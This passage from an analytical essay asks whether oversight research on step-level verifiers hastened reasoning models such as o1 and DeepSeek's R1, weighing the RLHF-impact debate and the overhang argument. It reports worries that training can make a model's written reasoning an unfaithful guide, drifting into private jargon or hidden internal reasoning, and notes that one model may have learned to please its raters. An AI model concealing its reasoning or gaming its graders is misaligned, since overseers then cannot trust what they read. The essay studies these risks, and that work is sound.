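OpenAI's spending on human step labels is the best candidate for such extra effort. But the labels were of little use for Google's and DeepSeek's models, and R1-Zero learned without any. So R1's training did not need the part of the research that was most plausibly done only because of interest in oversight.

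### Did the research feed into reasoning models?

The answer is fairly clear for R1, but outsiders can only guess about o1. DeepSeek used no learned verifier to reward R1's reasoning, although some of its researchers had worked on one.

Several commenters under *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), a forum post that criticises the model on safety grounds, thought OpenAI had probably used process supervision. One saw a difficulty in OpenAI's statement that it could not train user preferences or compliance with its policies onto the chain of thought. Another tentatively suggested that OpenAI might have used "process supervision for capabilities but not for safety", rewarding steps that helped to solve the problem while leaving the model free to write down thoughts that its developers might want to see.

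If the guess is right, what happened is close to the worst case for oversight researchers. A company would have taken the part of their method that raises scores and left out the part meant to favour reasoning that people endorse.

One argument for the guess, also from the discussion, is that learning to reason from scratch is hard, so OpenAI probably began with something more informative than final answers. R1-Zero seriously weakens that argument because it did start from scratch, though it doesn't show what OpenAI did.

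*o1 a technical primer* suggested that o1's verifier was probably some kind of learned reward model, but speculated that a substantial part of the checking, perhaps most of it, was automatic. Its evidence for automatic checking was that o1 improved greatly on tasks where answers can be checked and hardly at all in creative writing, but a learned verifier could also have produced this pattern.

### Would reasoning models have come later without it?

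The closest precedent is the argument over RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He reasoned that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field, that they weren't trying to speed up AI progress, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF.

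Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on the post. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and thought ChatGPT had about the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI research. Christiano replied that this would be 2% to 5% of the total investment Habryka had estimated for 2023. Habryka estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at eight to 16 weeks, while Christiano estimated one to four. Their estimates did not overlap even though ChatGPT was closely watched and had published user numbers. Nobody has comparable figures for the effect of verifier research.

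Much of their dispute was about how good the next-best method would have been. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially useless. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. *What just happened?* adds that OpenAI's human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations. The essay concedes that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular raters.

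R1 is much better evidence against the charge in the case of verifiers than Sydney was in the case of RLHF. Rewarding final answers was the obvious alternative to rewarding steps, and it produced a model about as good as o1 at mathematics. Christiano's argument that a good substitute was available therefore applies better to verifiers than to his own work on RLHF.

Christiano's argument that a small group of researchers is likely to have a small effect fits OpenAI's verifiers less well. Some of the people who built them later worked on o1, at the same company and on the same kind of problem. A small group can have a large effect if it works on the problem that is holding everyone else up. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation.

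Someone also has to think of a good substitute. According to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, researchers had explored the main ideas behind RLVR before o1 and R1 made them mainstream "(and effective)". The parenthesis matters because an idea can be published years before anyone makes it work.

Conjecture gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, knew about it for a few years before it became widely known and laboratories began training models to reason this way. *What just happened?* says that one researcher, Janus, knew of the technique more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise it widely, partly for fear of speeding up capabilities. Outcome rewards were much better known than chain-of-thought prompting was then, but the example shows why anyone who argues that "somebody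 would have done it" needs to specify when.

One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that the main effect anything has in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner and in a different way. By that standard, an available substitute reduces the effect of verifier research but does not eliminate it.

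### An illustrative calculation

Every figure in this example is invented except the release date of o1-preview, September 2024. Suppose verifier research did help OpenAI to meet that date. Without it, another team, perhaps also at OpenAI, would at some point have found that outcome rewards work at large scale. Suppose that team would have needed six more months to release a model. Then

speed-up = (date of discovery + 6 months) − September 2024.

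The last two columns give the odds that a defender and a critic of the research might assign to each date.

| Discovery without verifier research | First reasoning model | Speed-up (months) | Defender's odds | Critic's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | June 2024 | −3 | 10% | 0% |
| March 2024 | September 2024 | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| September 2024 | March 2025 | 6 | 25% | 40% |
| September 2025 | March 2026 | 18 | 5% | 40% |

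The defender's expected speed-up is −0.3 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.1 months. The critic's is 0 + 0 + 2.4 + 7.2 = 9.6 months. If there is only a 30% chance that verifier research helped OpenAI at all, and otherwise it didn't affect the date, the expected speed-ups fall to about 0.6 and 2.9 months.

The first row is negative because verifier research could have delayed reasoning models. For example, OpenAI might have lost time if it spent a year refining step labels that it later abandoned.

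Before R1 came out in January 2025, a critic could have added a row to the table in which outcome rewards never work, or work only many years later. That row would have dominated the average, since even a ten-year delay at 10% odds would add 12 months. R1 makes such a row very hard to defend, but R1 is consistent with all four rows in the table.

R1 does not show when reasoning models would have appeared without oversight research. It came out four months after o1-preview, but DeepSeek knew that o1 existed, so the gap shows how quickly a competitor could follow. DeepSeek would hardly have been faster without o1 to follow, so if it had been the next to find the method, the speed-up from oversight research would have been at least four months. If OpenAI would have found the method anyway, the speed-up could have been zero.

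### Did the harm outweigh the safety gain?

If oversight research made capabilities arrive earlier, that counts against it only if the earlier arrival did more harm than good. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give people and the ease with which they could then create dangerous technologies, a danger that would remain even if the system were kept under control. In his view, much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, so even a verifier that worked perfectly could do harm.

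*o1 is a bad idea* makes the narrower objection that training like o1's could make normal-looking reasoning a poor guide to what the model is doing. With an older model, a reader could assume, in a weak sense, that the written steps were how it reached its answer. Training like o1's rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, including phrases whose effect on the model doesn't match what they mean to a person.

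*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) judged reasoning models weakly positive for safety, provided they had little effect on when artificial general intelligence arrives. People can supervise more of a model's thinking if more of it is in readable text. The post also expected the first very capable systems to be too expensive to run in huge numbers, since o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle. It noted that such costs were falling about tenfold a year, so this protection would not last long.

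Reasoning also made a new kind of safety training possible. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the company's reasoning models the text of its safety rules, then training them to reason about those rules before answering. OpenAI reports that the models follow the rules very precisely, though it is assessing its own product. If verifier research did not make reasoning models arrive sooner, it also deserves no credit for making this safety benefit arrive sooner.

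*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* originally predicted that training on chains of thought would amount to process supervision, and counted that as a safety advantage. An edit to the post withdraws this and says that more reinforcement learning on the chain of thought would be bad for safety. R1 supports the correction, because DeepSeek rewarded results. Oversight research therefore looks less responsible for R1's reasoning, but R1 also lacks the process supervision that was supposed to make this kind of training safer.

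Readable reasoning may not last either. A commenter under *o1 is a bad idea* ranked four kinds of system:

- ordinary language models with some human-feedback training, assembled into larger systems;
- reasoning models trained with techniques that try to keep the chain of thought faithful;
- reasoning models without those techniques, whose chain of thought turns into a private jargon;
- models that reason internally without words.

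The commenter expected each item on the list to be more capable and less safe than the one before, and thought companies would willingly adopt them in turn. If so, reasoning models would be useful to overseers for a limited time, and developing them earlier would make that period both start and end earlier.

Christiano's more general defence is that delay also does harm. If people hold back an improvement, they underestimate what AI can do, and progress is more abrupt when they catch up. He called this gap an overhang. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. His argument would imply that o1's early release gave the world more warning and made a later jump in capabilities smaller.

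*What just happened?* criticizes the overhang argument because people used it to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would slow progress later. If safety researchers help remove every bottleneck, none will be left to slow progress. The essay adds that nobody can refute the argument, because it is always possible to imagine a worse history. Conjecture objects that closing an overhang simply means discovering capabilities sooner.

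Existing estimates suggest that getting o1 earlier would have a modest effect on timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* estimates that o1 and o3 left those timelines largely unchanged, or perhaps a year shorter. If reasoning models as a whole brought AGI about a year closer, developing them a few months earlier would presumably bring it forward by no more than those few months. However, the post relied on forecasting sites, where forecasts had already partly accounted for reasoning models, so the change in those forecasts may understate the total effect.

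Because the evidence is thin, the answer depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Conjecture argues that money and prestige already favour advancing capabilities, so people will find plausible excuses for it faster than they find objections. It therefore demands an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment, which means that uncertainty about timing counts against verifier research. Christiano expects by default that the accidental effect of safety research is small and asks critics for the details that would show otherwise, so the same uncertainty counts against the charge.

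### "R1 did not use it, so it did not matter"

R1's training can't show whether verifier research sped up o1, so it can't support the conclusion that the research had no effect. The research could have brought o1 forward by a year or made no difference to it. R1 would look the same in either case, because DeepSeek would still have seen o1 in September 2024, tried process reward models, found that they added too little to justify the extra compute, and succeeded with an answer checker.

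R1 does refute the claim of necessity, which removes the simplest version of the charge.

Without the earlier research, DeepSeek would have lacked not only a type of reward but also its experience with Math-Shepherd, a standard set of test problems, and advance knowledge of how step-level verifiers fail. It might have done just as well, or even saved time, but R1's developers had all of these, so their success doesn't show how a team without them would have done.

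R1 could be much better evidence if DeepSeek had internal results from before September 2024 in which long reasoning emerged from outcome rewards alone, because o1 could not have prompted them. Results that early from a laboratory that had never worked on verifiers would also help. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 comes closest, but it too followed o1-preview.

### "It had some influence, so it was decisive"

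Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating evidence of influence as proof of a speedup. They can show that the same people worked on verifiers and on o1, that later papers cite earlier ones, and that OpenAI used a learned scorer in its announcement. This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how much later o1 would have arrived without it.

Noam Brown's experience with games, the idea of a scratch pad, a strong base model and OpenAI's willingness to spend may all have helped determine when o1 appeared. If removing any one of them would have delayed o1 by a year, it doesn't follow that removing all four would have delayed it by four years, or that each deserves the blame for a full year, since they may only have worked together.

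Christiano made a related complaint about Habryka's $10 billion figure. He listed other things that had affected investment in AI, including Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He argued that if each had an effect as large as the one Habryka claimed, together they would add up to far more than the variation there was to explain.

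He later corrected himself. Independent influences partly cancel out, so a hundred of them could each move investment up or down by $10 billion while the total typically varied by only $100 billion. A single cause can therefore have a sizeable effect and still explain just 1% of the variation. Verifier research may well have mattered in this way without having a large enough effect to determine when reasoning models arrived.

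Conjecture would not find this reassuring, because small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. This is a good argument for a norm of caution across the field, but it doesn't establish how much the verifier papers contributed.

*What just happened?* makes a different accusation, which R1 hardly affects. It argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account, though it leaves open whether accelerating AI was bad for the world. Researchers can be careless about side effects even if a competitor's method happens to make those effects irrelevant. This charge is about conduct, so the evidence for it would be what researchers knew and said when they did the work.

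### Can anyone test the claim that the influence moved?

A critic can respond to R1 by arguing that verifier research still mattered in other ways, such as persuading laboratories to invest, reranking answers, training models for open-ended tasks, or contributing to the later return of learned verifiers for proofs. Each suggestion is reasonable, but together they risk making the charge impossible to refute, because a critic can always name another route when the evidence rules one out. The overhang argument, which people often use to defend safety research, has the same weakness.

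The remedy is to state each route separately, along with what would count against it.

| Where the influence went | What would count against it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Planning records that fund reasoning without relying on verifier results | OpenAI has not published such records |
| Reranking | A simple vote that does as well as the learned scorer | The scorer probably added several points to o1's AIME result; R1 left little to add |
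| Open-ended tasks | Equally good results from judges that owe nothing to oversight research | Preference models owe it a good deal; the link to rubrics is weak |
| Proofs | Developers who reached the method without the earlier work | DeepSeekMath-V2 cites none of the main papers, but one of its developers had worked on Math-Shepherd |

Dates rule out more than this table does. DeepSeek published its proof verifier in November 2025, so the verifier can't have brought forward a model released in September 2024. The same applies to rubric rewards, which spread in 2025. If these methods owe something to oversight research, that supports a new charge about later systems, not the original one.

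Reranking is old enough that it could have contributed to o1, but o1's scores with a single answer suggest that it explains little of the model's performance. The original charge could still hold if oversight research sped up capabilities through persuasion, or if OpenAI used a learned verifier in o1's training after all. OpenAI's records and former employees could in principle settle both questions, but the public evidence is not enough to do so.

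*What just happened?* makes predictions that can be tested later. It says that using scalable oversight to grade tasks that nobody can yet verify "might be the next big capabilities bottleneck". It predicts that most of this work will be good enough to produce training data for current models but not to oversee much more capable ones reliably.

The case for this would be weaker if laboratories made rapid progress on such tasks with methods that did not come from oversight research, or if the new verifiers reliably caught errors made by much stronger models. Researchers can test the second possibility now by planting known errors in a stronger model's work and counting how many the verifier finds.
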